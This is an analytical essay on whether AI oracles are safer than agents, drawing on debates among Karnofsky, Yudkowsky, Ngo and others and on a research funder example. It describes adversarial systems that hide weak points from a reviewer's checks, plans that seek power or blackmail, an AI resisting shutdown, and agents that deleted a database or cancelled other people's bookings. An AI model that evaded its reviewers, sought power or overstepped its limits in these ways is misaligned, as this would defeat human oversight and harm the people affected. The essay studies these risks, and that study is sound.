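# Answering and acting as a matter of degree in AI safety

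## What does it mean for an AI to answer rather than act?

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. According to LessWrong's wiki page *Oracle AI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name. People have since proposed oracles many times as a way to use a very capable system without letting it act freely in the world. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed methods for controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. More recently, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the term to systems that could answer questions at a superhuman level without pursuing goals of their own.

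The argument for oracles, AIs that only answer questions, is that answering is safer than acting because a bad answer does nothing until somebody acts on it. The objection is that every answer is an action, because people respond to it and their response changes what happens. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) grants that even an oracle "may be viewed as an agent". One can accept the objection and still hold that some outputs are further from action than others, but that position requires some way to measure the distance.

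### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AI into types, which Katja Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 15*, a post for an online reading group. An oracle only answers questions; a pocket calculator is a narrow oracle that is superhuman at arithmetic. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts in the world on its own to pursue aims that may be open-ended and long-term. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, adds that a genie's orders are limited in scope, so it can complete them with a bounded amount of effort. Bostrom grants that genies and sovereigns differ little, and that each type could more or less emulate the others. His remaining type is the tool, "a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", as quoted by a commenter on the reading group's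 next post, *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*.

The idea of a tool AI came into the debate largely through Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of an organisation that worked on AI risk. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. In his account, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. The tool then summarises that calculation for a person, including the action's likely consequences and the next-best options, while the agent executes the action. Where programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can switch the system between summarising and executing. Karnofsky thought a general AI in tool mode could be "far more safe" than the same AI in agent mode.

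These definitions classify systems differently. Karnofsky insists that his tool is different from an oracle, because the oracles he had read about were agents with goals, locked in a box. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) likewise describes an oracle as a confined system that can affect the outside only by answering questions over a single output channel. For Bostrom, an oracle can be either a tool without goals or a rational agent that can act only through its answers. Arbital classifies oracles as a type of genie.

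Much of the confusion comes from mixing up two questions: what a system's outputs can reach, and whether the system chooses those outputs to pursue a goal. It helps to classify systems only by what their outputs can reach. An oracle is then any AI system whose only intended influence on the world is through its answers, whether or not it has goals. An agent is an AI system that carries out steps in the world itself, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. Under these definitions, genies and sovereigns are both agents, and Karnofsky's tool is a kind of oracle. The word "intended" is needed because builders decide which channels to allow, and they can get this wrong.

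### Three measures of degree

Output bandwidth is how much information a system can output, measured in bits. One bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. Ten such questions can single out one research project from a list of 1,024, because each question can halve the list, so naming one project carries at most 10 bits. In general, a choice among n permitted answers carries at most log2(n) bits, where 2 raised to the power log2(n) equals n.

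The "at most" is needed because an answer that everybody already expected gives them less information. Bits count the different messages a system could have sent, regardless of their consequences. A yes to a grant of ten thousand dollars and a yes to a grant of ten million are one bit each. The low-bandwidth oracle, a proposal built on this measure, may only pick from a short list of answers believed to be safe.

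The causal path is the chain of events from a system's output to an effect in the world. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes a model that classifies new chemical structures as useful drugs or not. Doctors run trials on the candidates and then decide whether to give any of them to patients. A good deal of chemistry and at least one trial come between the classification and a patient taking the drug. The length of the path depends on which effect is considered, since the same classification is a single step away from changing a laboratory's shortlist.

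Human deliberation is an informed decision that a person makes between the system's output and its effect, with the time and power to refuse. An employee who has ten seconds per case does not deliberate, and neither does one who cannot follow the material or who would lose the job by refusing. Deliberation is also separate from path length, since a long path can consist entirely of computer programs and a short one can wait a month for a person's decision. The amount of deliberation can also fall while the system stays the same. Gwern's essay observes that the more users trust a tool, the less they check its answers before carrying them out.

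### One funder, four set-ups

Suppose a funder has 1,024 research projects to consider and one AI model to help. The funder can use the model in four ways. A programme officer can pick a project and ask the model whether to fund it, yes or no. The officer can ask the model to name the one project most worth funding, or to write a 50-page plan for the whole budget. Or the funder can give the model access to its bank account and let the model release the money itself.

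| Set-up | Output bandwidth | Path from output to payment | Human deliberation before payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no to one project | 1 bit | Officer reads, decides and orders payment; bank pays | Officer can study one application |
| Names one of 1,024 | 10 bits | Officer reads, decides and orders payment; bank pays | Officer can study the named application, but has 1,023 others to compare it with |
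| 50-page funding plan | Tens of thousands of bits or more | Officer reads the plan and turns it into many separate grants; bank pays | Officer has a long argument to judge and 1,024 applications behind it |
| Releases the money | From 10 bits upwards | Bank pays | None, unless the funder adds an approval step |

The figure for the plan is a rough estimate. Fifty pages at 500 words each make 25,000 words. Even if grammar and good sense left only two choices for each word, the plan would carry 25,000 bits, and real prose leaves more choice than that. If the model only names a project, the funder could list every possible answer in advance and have somebody review the list. Nobody could do this for the plans, because even two choices per word allow 2^25,000 of them, a number with more than 7,500 digits.

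In the bottom row, the number of bits depends on how the grant can be paid out. If the grant has a fixed size and goes to a single project, the model's payment order is a choice among 1,024 possibilities and carries 10 bits, the same as when the model only names a project. If the model may pay any combination of projects, it makes 1,024 separate yes-or-no choices, which carry up to 1,024 bits, or more if it also sets the amounts. This is still far fewer bits than the plan carries. An agent can therefore have a much narrower output than an oracle that writes at length, which is one reason to keep the measures separate.

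The table measures the causal path only as far as the payment. Extending the path to a research result would add the same steps to every set-up, because somebody has to hire staff, run experiments and write up what happened. The researchers will also deliberate during these steps and may prevent a dangerous experiment, but by then the money has left the account, so they cannot prevent a wasted grant.

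As for deliberation, suppose that reading one application properly takes an hour. The officer needs that hour to check a yes or no, but needs 1,024 hours, or nearly 26 forty-hour weeks, to check that the project the model named is the best of the 1,024. In an afternoon, the officer can find out whether the named project is good, but has to trust the model's comparison with the others. The plan contains the model's reasons as well as its choices, so part of what the officer knows about the projects now comes from the document under review.

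Small changes to how a model is set up can move it a long way on this measure. Bostrom considers a preview function for genies and sovereigns, in which the system describes what it will do before it does it. If the paying model had a preview, and an officer had the time and power to say no, its decisions would get nearly as much human deliberation as those of the model that names a project. Conversely, a programmer could connect the yes-or-no model to a script that pays out on every yes. The model would still output a single bit, but nobody would review it before the money was paid.

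### Three sources of harm

A bad grant can come about in quite different ways, and a safeguard that stops one may do nothing about another.

An accidental error is a wrong or harmful output that was not selected for causing harm or getting past a check. For example, the model might confuse two applicants with the same surname, or misread a budget, and recommend a hopeless project. Such a mistake can be very expensive, but it isn't tailored to the officer's blind spots, so if the officer misses it, the cause is bad luck or bad checking.

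An adversarial system selects its outputs to bring about an effect its users would reject, and it takes their checks into account when doing so. This definition does not require malice or awareness. For example, the model might favour a project that would buy more computing hardware for systems like itself. It could then argue for the project on the points this officer tends to verify and leave the weak points in places the officer tends to skip.

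In the remaining case, the user wants the harm. Bostrom notes that people might misuse an oracle even when it works as intended. An officer who means to steer money to a friend's laboratory could ask for a funding plan that will get through the board, and receive an excellent one. No error has occurred, and the model hasn't gone against anyone's instructions. The person who decides what to do with the output intends the harm, so any protection has to come from the model's refusal or from other people, such as the board.

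Recent incidents are not always easy to classify. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task at a company in April and deleted the company's database and its backups. Unless the deletion served some further end, it was an accidental error. The paper also describes an agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. This case is less clear. The agent freed a spot by taking it from someone else, so in a sense it chose that person's loss. Whether the agent was adversarial depends on whether the user would have rejected the booking on learning how it was made, and on whether the agent took into account that someone might check.

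### Systems that move between set-ups

In present systems, the funder's four set-ups are more like four requests than four products. Raghavan and Schneier describe AI moving within a few years from playing chess to answering questions in conversation, and then to agents that browse the web, deploy code, send email and move money with real accounts and credentials. An officer could ask such a system in a chat window whether one project is sound, then ask for the best of the 1,024, then ask for a plan, and then tell it to pay. The model and the chat window would be the same throughout. Whether the system is an oracle or an agent depends on which request it is handling and which permissions it has at that moment.

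The officer also can't always tell from the reply whether the system has acted. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) calls an oracle "agentic" if it has at least one of two capabilities. The first is autonomous control, meaning that it breaks a goal into parts, generates its own intermediate queries, revises its plan and decides when to stop. The second is access to an environment of files, databases, tools and web resources, which it can inspect and sometimes modify. In either case, the caller receives only a response. So a one-word "yes" about a project may come after the system has searched the web, run code and changed entries in the funder's database. The search queries and database changes carry many more bits than the single bit in the "yes", and they take effect before the officer reads anything. A count of output bandwidth therefore has to cover all the channels, and a system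 that edits a database while producing its answer is an agent in the sense defined above, however short its answer is.

Karnofsky met an early form of this difficulty in 2012, when some people objected that a tool would have to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. He replied that a tool treats its existing data as fixed, apart perhaps from a small set of safe retrieval steps chosen beforehand. If more data would help, the tool reports what to collect and why, and people can gradually hand over more of the collecting as experience shows which steps of human review are unnecessary. *From AGI to ASI* counts economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight as a significant driver toward autonomy, and this pressure could lead people to drop review steps sooner.

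## Why do some hold that the distinction is empty?

Karnofsky sketched his tool AI in a few lines of code for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. The program turns a user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes, loops through every possible action and keeps the one whose predicted outcome scores highest. Its last line reports that action to the user, whereas the last line of an agent's program would execute it.

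The difference between answering and acting is one line of code, the last. This makes the distinction clear but also makes it look insubstantial, because everything that takes intelligence happens before that line. Critics have given at least four separate arguments that the distinction matters little or not at all. These arguments have different premises and support different conclusions.

### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky in 2012

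Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the organisation Karnofsky was criticising, wrote a long reply. Karnofsky had complained that the organisation had published almost nothing on why an advanced AI would have to be an agent. Yudkowsky answered that tool AI was one of a great many proposals, and that it had not been the obvious solution to John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky or I. J. Good, who had all thought about machine intelligence decades earlier. He therefore did not think it had been negligent to pass over it.

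Karnofsky also expected AI to develop into tools anyway, since most software makes suggestions to people. Yudkowsky thought this picture of software was an illusion. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. People mostly see the small part of software that involves them in decisions. Involving a person takes time and often adds little, so engineers usually avoid it.

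Yudkowsky's technical objections began with Karnofsky's loop over "every possible action". No program can run it for a hard problem, and even Google Maps does not check every route. He gave the example of the Rubik's Cube, for which it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that improved on humanity's results would have to do original computer science and write its own code. The short loop therefore stands in for a powerful and inventive search.

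Reporting a plan to a user is also hard. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could tell a player to move a pawn, but the full explanation was a tree of billions of move sequences. A planner might name a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm that the protein would fold as claimed. Programmers might then require that the user understand the plan. The program would then have to choose explanations by predicting their effect on the user's beliefs, and small errors in what it maximises would become dangerous.

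Yudkowsky used an example from a reader of Karnofsky's critique to show what can go wrong when a program aims at accurate predictions. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and close, having predicted that the patient will respond by ending their life. This eliminates the disease at no cost, which counts as a success for the program. A program that aims at good results instead may tell the user something false because the user's belief in it would lead to those results.

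None of this means the distinction is empty, and Yudkowsky did not say it was. He accepted that a report-only planner might be the best design, but objected that it would need most of the same difficult parts as an agent, including a model of the world and a way to find the user and the user's wishes inside that model. He also described a gradient of risk between sending plans through people and acting directly, and admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what a person's approval adds. By the end of the exchange, both men saw some benefit, which Karnofsky claimed was large and Yudkowsky had not measured.

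### Every output has effects

The best-known statement against the distinction comes from a long written conversation in September 2021 between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. Ngo suggested that some uses of AI seemed less dangerous because they involved solving intellectual problems rather than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied, "Every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world."

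The argument that the distinction is empty has two premises. The first is that an action is anything a system does that changes the world. The second is that every output changes the world, if only by changing what a reader believes. If both are true, every output is an action, so a system that only answers is also acting.

Those who call the distinction empty are right that every output has some effect, and an oracle whose answers affected nobody would be useless. But outputs can differ enormously in how large their effects are and how far they spread. If having any effect counts as acting, then a pocket calculator acts when it changes what an accountant writes down, and we would need a new word for the difference between the calculator and a program that can empty the accountant's bank account.

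A commenter on the published conversation used Pac-Man as an example. A program that plays Pac-Man produces outcomes in the world, but even a perfect strategy for the game hurts nobody. A system becomes dangerous when it reasons about a subject in which very good strategies do hurt people. The commenter assumed that Yudkowsky knew this, and Yudkowsky's next sentence supports that assumption. He said that it makes no difference whether the programmers describe a powerful AI's task as intellectual if the AI has bad aims and its outputs can set off dangerous chains of events. Systems range widely in how easily their outputs can set off such chains.

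Yudkowsky also asked readers not to present any of his replies as his main argument, because he fits each one to what the other person doubts. Here he was answering Ngo's distinction between intellectual and practical work. Elsewhere in the same conversation, he ranked tasks by danger himself. He thought a safe system would be a lot easier to build if it only output machine-checkable proofs. Science that uses only observations the AI had no part in causing was, in his ranking, somewhere between mathematics and active science.

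Ngo then suggested that causal impact is a "very continuous variable", and that good science needs much less of it than running a company does. Yudkowsky replied that the amount of impact matters less than the abilities a system needs to have any impact at all. For people in the 16th century, making a single mRNA vaccine would have been nearly as hard as making millions.

This objection is better than the remark about outputs because it gives a reason why a small effect might be as worrying as a large one. But vaccines are an unusually favourable example, since almost all the difficulty lies in the first dose. A system could persuade one programme officer to approve one bad grant without being able to persuade a thousand funders, which is much harder.

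### Asking for the next move

The conversion argument starts from what people can do with an oracle once they have one.

1. A capable enough oracle can answer the question "Given this goal and everything observed so far, what should happen next?"
2. A short program can ask that question, carry out the answer, record the result and ask again.
3. Together, the oracle and the short program pursue a goal in the world, which makes them an agent.
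4. So anyone who has an oracle also has an agent, give or take a few lines of code.

A program could steer a car by asking an AI ten times a second which way to turn the wheel and following its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains the world instead of acting in it, but warns that a bad actor could turn it into an unguarded agent in the same way, by asking what to do to reach some goal and continuously feeding it the observations that follow each action. The paper calls for technical guardrails, security measures and laws to prevent this.

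The first three steps look sound to me, at least for very capable oracles, but the conclusion puts too much weight on the extra program being short. Sending an email takes very little code once it has been drafted, yet people care a great deal whether it was sent. The extra code gives the model access to the steering wheel or the bank account, and a funder who has never granted that access does not lose money merely because the model could work out how to spend it. The argument does establish that an oracle's safety depends on the whole arrangement, including its connections and the people who can change them, so an oracle can become unsafe without any change to the model.

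In the comments on the post announcing *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one critic thought an oracle might very easily become an agent by accident. On this view, any consistent process that carries the oracle's outputs into the world is enough, even if nothing reports the results back. The critic agreed that people can choose to create agents but doubted that they can easily choose not to. Suppose that, after a year of good recommendations, a grants officer approves whatever project the model names. Nobody has programmed a loop, but the model's answers now reliably lead to payments, and the results also get back to the model because next year's applications will reflect this year's grants.

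Another commenter went further and held that an AI is an agent if anyone acts on its advice in any way. Someone replying in the same thread rejected this, arguing that a powerful agent is worrying because it selects its outputs to cause a particular outcome, even when people try to prevent that outcome. If people plan to respond differently, the agent has to change its outputs to get the same outcome. An oracle that works as intended selects its answers by some standard such as truth, regardless of what people plan to do with them.

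Suppose a council asks an honest surveyor whether a bridge is safe. The surveyor would write the same report for a cautious council as for a miserly one, while a contractor who wanted the repair work would tailor the report to the council. Even if the council acts on the surveyor's report, the surveyor did not write it to bring about a particular decision, as the contractor would have.

The reply depends on builders having produced such an oracle, and its author set aside answers that come true because people believe them. It also faces a hard case, raised later in the thread, in which someone asks an oracle what code to put into a robot and installs the answer directly. The robot then runs that code, even if the oracle chose it only because it was a correct answer.

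The conversion argument also depends on its first premise holding over long stretches of work, and Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether it does. Yudkowsky compared building a system that can do science but not take over the world to building one that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. He thought that in both cases, what the system learned from the first task would carry over to the second. Ngo expected training to leave gaps. A system trained on experiments lasting hours or days might be excellent at reading the results and still lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to remember for that long, so running it in a loop would produce a poor agent.

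Ngo's evidence was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, which could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky attributed this to a mass of memorised shallow patterns, and doubted that enlarging such models would be enough to produce a true general AI. Five years later, AI systems that answer questions also operate real accounts, which weakens the hope that answering and acting would stay separate by themselves. This is weaker evidence against Ngo's narrower claim, because AI companies have been trying hard to build agents, and we don't know how agentic their models would have become if trained only to answer.

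### Grades and moves

Unlike the conversion argument, which involves adding a loop to the model, the relabelling argument concerns whether anything inside an unmodified model could make it an agent.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and his co-authors say that a chess-playing AI is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while a classifier that learns to assign the right labels to its observations is not. The critic in the comments on the paper replied that one could easily train a classifier to grade chess moves by quality. Anyone who treats the top grade as a choice of move then has a chess player, although the only change is that people now call the model's outputs "moves". Similarly, describing a language model as merely predicting the next piece of text does not tell us much.

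Some hold that the distinction is empty because a grader and a player can be the same model. If they are, they argue, nothing inside the model makes one an agent and the other not, so the difference between them is only a matter of description.

I think the relabelling argument is right except for its last step. Calling a grade a move does not play it. A person or program still has to make the top-graded move on the board, and an inspector can check whether that connection exists. If we classify systems by what their outputs can reach, two copies of the same model can be an oracle in one place and an agent in another. The relabelling argument does not undermine that definition, but it does refute the common reassurance that a system must be safe because it "only" classifies or "only" predicts. Those words describe how to read the outputs, and people can later start reading them differently.

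In another reply in the thread, a commenter argued that training is more likely to create a dangerous agent when it rewards outcomes, measures them over longer periods, has the system interact more tightly with the world, and places more of the world between the system and the outcome. At one extreme, developers would train a system on a company's share price while it took many actions a second for years. At the other, they would score each output on its own and ignore what it caused. Calling a grader a player does not remove this difference, because the label does not change what developers selected the system for.

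The critic agreed that there is a spectrum and that the Scientist AI proposals push away from agency, but still objected to how sharply the paper drew its line and to safeguards that looked likely to break down against superhuman systems. Another commenter pointed out that if agency makes a model more capable for a given amount of computing power, a less agentic model will need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra computing power might bring back some of the agency. The commenter suspected that the net effect might depend on which ability the model has to reach, and was unsure whether anyone could work it out without experiments.

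Chess also favors the critic's argument, because a position usually offers only a few dozen legal moves, so a program can grade every one and choose the best. There are far too many possible 50-page funding plans for a computer to list. A program that grades plans can therefore act as a planner only after something has come up with plans worth grading.

### The search for a plan

According to the plan-search argument, coming up with the plan is the dangerous part, and it doesn't matter who carries the plan out. In *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon, who writes on LessWrong, paraphrases a conversation about this with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. They imagine that somebody has built an oracle with great care, made it as honest and as easy to interpret as possible, and asked it for a plan to cure cancer. Wentworth's reasoning goes roughly like this:

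1. Of all possible plans, very few would cure cancer.
2. Most plans that would work involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost any difficult aim, and rely on something that chooses its steps by their results.
3. Most ways of acquiring power are hostile to human values, because those values are complicated and a plan has to get a great deal right to respect them.
4. So a search for plans that work will mostly turn up plans that are hostile to human values, whether or not the system doing the search can act.

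The third step rests on the claim that it takes few bits to specify a process that does whatever works, and many more to specify what people value. Suppose, for illustration, that specifying a plan that respects human values takes 20 more bits than specifying one that works. Then about one working plan in 2^20, or roughly a million, respects them. The chance of finding an acceptable plan among 100 working plans drawn at random would be about 1 in 10,000, and each additional bit would halve it. Wentworth suspects that many people picture an oracle producing 100 plans of which perhaps half are pretty reasonable.

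Raemon doubts that a researcher who read the plans to throw out the bad ones could always recognise them, and adds that there would be a great many to read before a good one turned up. The argument would hold even if people could check plans perfectly, because they could reject every harmful plan and still be left without a cure.

A weakness of the 20-bit calculation is that it draws plans at random, which no real oracle would do. A model trained on human writing would tend to propose things people already do, such as drug trials, and those plans are a tiny and unusually benign share of all possible plans. Raemon considers training the oracle to give only plans that seem reasonable, but isn't sure whether this makes things better or worse, since a harmful plan can also seem reasonable. Much then depends on how far a successful plan has to depart from what people have already tried, which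 nobody knows in the case of cancer.

Ngo's reply, in the comments on *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, was to put other tasks in place of the cancer cure and see whether the argument still worked. In the order he gave them, with the cancer cure in its place, they were:

- beating a grandmaster at chess
- writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics
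- founding a billion-dollar company
- curing cancer
- founding a ten-trillion-dollar company
- taking over the USA
- solving the alignment problem
- taking over the galaxy

Ngo wrote that the same reasoning clearly fails for chess and very likely fails for the poem, and he guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to suppose that it holds for taking over the galaxy. It must start to hold somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the four steps. People need a lot of agency to cure cancer, but they are also badly suited to many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why chess programs beat them so easily. Ngo asked why a system less agentic than a person could not also beat people at curing cancer.

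Several commenters tried to supply the missing premise. One proposed that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system can probably solve it, whereas starting a billion-dollar company is both hard and entangled. That seems a sensible way to order the tasks, but it doesn't fix the threshold, and someone in the thread asked why danger should not begin with tasks half as tricky, or ten times as tricky. Another commenter tried to find a task definitely past the threshold. A special-purpose algorithm might make a billion dollars on the stock market, but a system that builds a company to sell a real product has to outwit established rivals, and it is then close to realising that it could outwit people in general.

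Other commenters denied that even chess is safe. A sufficiently powerful system whose only aim is to beat a grandmaster might armour its servers so that nobody could switch it off, or drug its opponent. One commenter imagined a player asking an oracle for the plan most likely to win. Instead of suggesting a chess move, the oracle might tell the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster takes this as a threat to reveal an affair and deliberately loses. The player need not know why the advice worked.

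Ngo agreed that an arbitrarily powerful optimiser is dangerous with almost any task, but he was asking how agentic the first AI able to do a given task would have to be. Real chess programs play far better than any person without resorting to blackmail. Another commenter observed that programmers can describe the whole space of chess moves and confine the search to it, so threats are not among the options, but nobody knows how to describe the space of cancer cures that way.

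The dispute therefore depends largely on which abilities arrive first. Evolution suited people more to building civilisations than to mathematics, so they came to dominate the planet while the Riemann hypothesis remains unsolved. Ngo hoped that AI systems would instead do groundbreaking science while they were still comparatively bad at seizing power. He accepted that this cannot last, because a general enough system could take over the world even if that were the task it was worst at.

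In the earlier conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky had mostly expected the useful interval to be short. He guessed at less than five years between AI of roughly human ability and AI that would destroy the world if someone ran it with much more computing power. He also doubted that the safe tasks were worth enough. He wanted a "pivotal act", a feat that would stop everybody else from building a world-destroying AI, and he knew of none that required only theorem-proving. If a rock could save the world, he said, he could build a very safe rock. Ngo expected people to begin by using such systems to create wealth and make useful scientific advances. A hospital or a research funder can benefit from a system that does only that, so Yudkowsky's objection matters much less to them than to somebody looking for a pivotal act.

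### How far each argument reaches

The arguments apply differently to the funder's four set-ups. Every output has effects, from the one-bit answer to the payment of the money, so that argument proves that the scale has no zero point but cannot help the funder choose a set-up. A short script could convert any of the three answering set-ups into the paying one, so the funder has reason to guard against conversion. The relabelling argument shows that a funder who inspects only the model, and not its connections, cannot tell which set-up is in use.

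How many possible plans a model searches doesn't depend on whether it answers or acts. A model that names one of 1,024 projects searches only a short list of proposals written by people, and so does a model that pays one of those projects directly. A model that writes a 50-page plan searches a vastly larger space, although it spends no money. By this argument, an oracle that writes such a plan may be more dangerous than an agent that can pay a project on the list.

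Neither slowing the oracle down nor ordinary supervision would help with this. The funder could allow one question a year and have a committee read every page, and that would not change which plans work. But the argument needs a task hard enough that most of the plans that work are harmful, and nobody in the exchange could say how hard that is. The argument shows that answering and acting share a danger only for tasks beyond that point, so it gives no reason to treat them alike for easier tasks.

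## If there is no sharp line, is there still a difference of degree?

Two things can differ even when there is no sharp boundary between them. Inferring that they don't differ because there is no such boundary is called the continuum fallacy. For example, nobody can name the sip of beer that turns a sober driver into a drunk one, and each sip makes almost no difference, but a driver who has had eight pints is far more likely to crash than one who has had none.

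An AI system that writes emails can move from answering towards acting in equally small steps. Suppose it shows each draft to its user and sends it after a week unless the user objects. Its maker then shortens the wait one second at a time until, after 604,800 cuts, each email goes out as soon as it is written. The user started with a week to stop each email and ends up with no chance to, but no single cut made the difference.

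Philosophers call an argument built on such a series a sorites. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, the series must order its members along a dimension that determines whether a word applies. For the emails, that dimension is the length of the wait. So anyone who uses the series to argue that answering gradually becomes acting has already ordered the systems and can't consistently deny that they can be ordered.

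Pointing to a difference of degree is a good reply to the claim that answering and acting are the same because every output has some effect. But it is not enough for safety, because the less dangerous option can still be dangerous. A furnace at 600 degrees is much cooler than one at 900, but it will still burn you. The reply also doesn't address the other arguments that the distinction is empty, since adding a loop to an oracle, or searching for a plan that works, is just as dangerous even if answering and acting differ in degree.

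### What a graded version has to do

If people are going to rely on a difference of degree to keep them safe, it has to meet three conditions:

1. **Order.** Given two systems, it can tell us which is closer to acting, at least in most of the cases that matter.
2. **Risk.** With the model and the task held fixed, a system closer to acting carries more risk.
3. **Recombination.** If many small answers together do the work of one large answer, they get at least as high a grade as the large one.

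Recombination needs a condition of its own, because ten yes-or-no answers can convey as much as one answer that names a project. A limit on each answer therefore does little unless somebody also counts the answers. The same is true of drinking. A bigger glass of the same beer does make a driver more dangerous, but limiting the size of the glass wouldn't keep customers sober, because they could order eight small ones. The pub has to count what each customer drinks over the evening.

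Human deliberation can fail in the same way. Suppose a company requires a director's signature for any purchase above $10,000. If an employee splits a $50,000 order into six equal invoices, none of them needs a signature, so the director never considers the purchase even though the rule was followed as written.

The risk condition is harder to meet than it looks, partly because some ways of grading agency were not meant to measure danger. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) ties agency to behaviour organised around an aim, so waiting, monitoring or asking for clarification can be highly agentic even though little happens outside the system. On this account, an AI that stops to ask whether its user really wants to delete a database might show more agency than one that deletes it on command. This may well be a sensible way to use the word "agency", but it would be a poor measure of danger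 because it can give the more careful system the higher score.

Delay causes a different problem. The relief valve on a boiler opens by itself when the pressure gets too high. If an engineer had to approve each opening, the causal path would be longer and a person would deliberate, but the boiler would be more likely to explode. Adding steps and people can reduce risk only where waiting does little harm. That is true of most grants, since a funder can usually take another month to decide.

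### One bit to a valve, 300 pages to a committee

Suppose a model watches the water level behind a dam and decides whether to open a large valve. Its output is one bit, which a motor carries out with no person in between. The dam's owner also has the model write a 300-page report on the dam's future, which a committee discusses for three months before voting. By the same rough count used for the 50-page funding plan, the report carries at least 150,000 bits. The report is much closer to unrestricted action than the valve decision is if we measure by output bandwidth, but much further from it if we measure by causal path and human deliberation.

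Both rankings capture something that matters. One wrong bit can flood a valley before anybody has checked it. But the valve has only two positions, so engineers can work out beforehand what each would do at a given water level and fit a lock that keeps the valve from opening when people are downstream. Any harm from the report would come more slowly, but nobody could list all its possible effects in advance. It might persuade the committee to raise the dam, dismiss a safety inspector or buy its next ten models from the same company.

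Adding up scores for each system doesn't settle the conflict, because the result depends on how the factors are weighted. Suppose, for illustration, that we score each system out of ten for high bandwidth, a short path and lack of deliberation. The report gets 9, 2 and 1, and the valve gets 1, 10 and 10. With equal weights, the valve comes out as more dangerous, by 21 to 12. If bandwidth counts three times as much as each of the others, the report does, by 30 to 23. There is no general rule for how many bits should count as much as an hour of deliberation. Someone worried about a faulty sensor would choose very different weights from someone worried about a model that is trying to mislead the committee.

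We can still rank some systems without weights. If one system is at least as close to acting as another on all three measures, and closer on at least one, it ranks higher whatever the weights are. Mathematicians call this a partial order because it leaves some pairs unranked.

A partial order can rank five of the six pairs among the funder's four set-ups. This assumes that the paying model sends a fixed sum to one project, and that the path counts as equal for the three answering set-ups, since an officer has to order the payment in each. The yes-or-no model ranks below the other three. The model that names a project ranks below the one that writes a plan, because it outputs fewer bits and is easier to check. It also ranks below the paying model, which outputs the same 10 bits with a shorter path and no deliberation. The plan-writing model and the paying model can't be ranked against each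 other because the first outputs more bits but the second has a shorter path, the same kind of conflict as between the report and the valve.

### A scale or a profile

Some recent work uses a single scale. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) calls agency "graded rather than binary". It places an image classifier near the bottom because it predicts but does not act, and language models that plan and carry out tasks in several steps further up. The scale looks natural because these examples differ in many ways at once. The classifier outputs little, changes nothing by itself and leaves a person to use the label. Systems that are high in one respect and low in another are harder to place on the scale.

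*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates two of these respects, agency and autonomy. It defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends on tools. An agent that can call a calculator but cannot browse the web has little agency. Autonomy is how far an agent's designers intend it to work without its user. On these definitions, a program that uses its calculator all day without consulting anybody has low agency and high autonomy. One that can edit any file but asks permission for each edit has more agency and less autonomy. A single score would hide that new tools would change the first program most, while removing the permission step would change the second most.

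Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality separately. The grades form an "agentic profile", which can describe anything from a narrow assistant to a highly autonomous general-purpose system. They argue that each dimension raises its own questions about design, operation and governance. This seems to be the strongest reason to keep a profile, because a safeguard usually acts on one dimension. For example, an approval step limits a system's autonomy but does not make it less general.

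The dimensions of a profile can be combined in ways other than addition. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes three "pillars of agency", each a matter of degree: affordances (roughly, what a system is able to do), goal-directedness and intelligence. The paper calls a system agentic only if it can make choices in all three senses, which works more like multiplication than addition, since a zero anywhere makes the product zero. It therefore looks for safety in removing goals altogether while also limiting affordances, and considers limiting intelligence for narrow systems. If the pillars do combine this way, bringing one of them close to zero could achieve more than slightly reducing all three. But unless that pillar is exactly zero, the product can still be large if another pillar is very large.

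Nobody has settled which dimensions belong in a profile. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) collected the attributes of agentic AI from 21 scholarly works. Most of them recur from author to author, but one author had only recently introduced the term "temporal coherence", which concerns an agent's memory. Memory is missing from the three measures too, although it matters for recombination, because a model that remembers its earlier answers can fit the next one to them.

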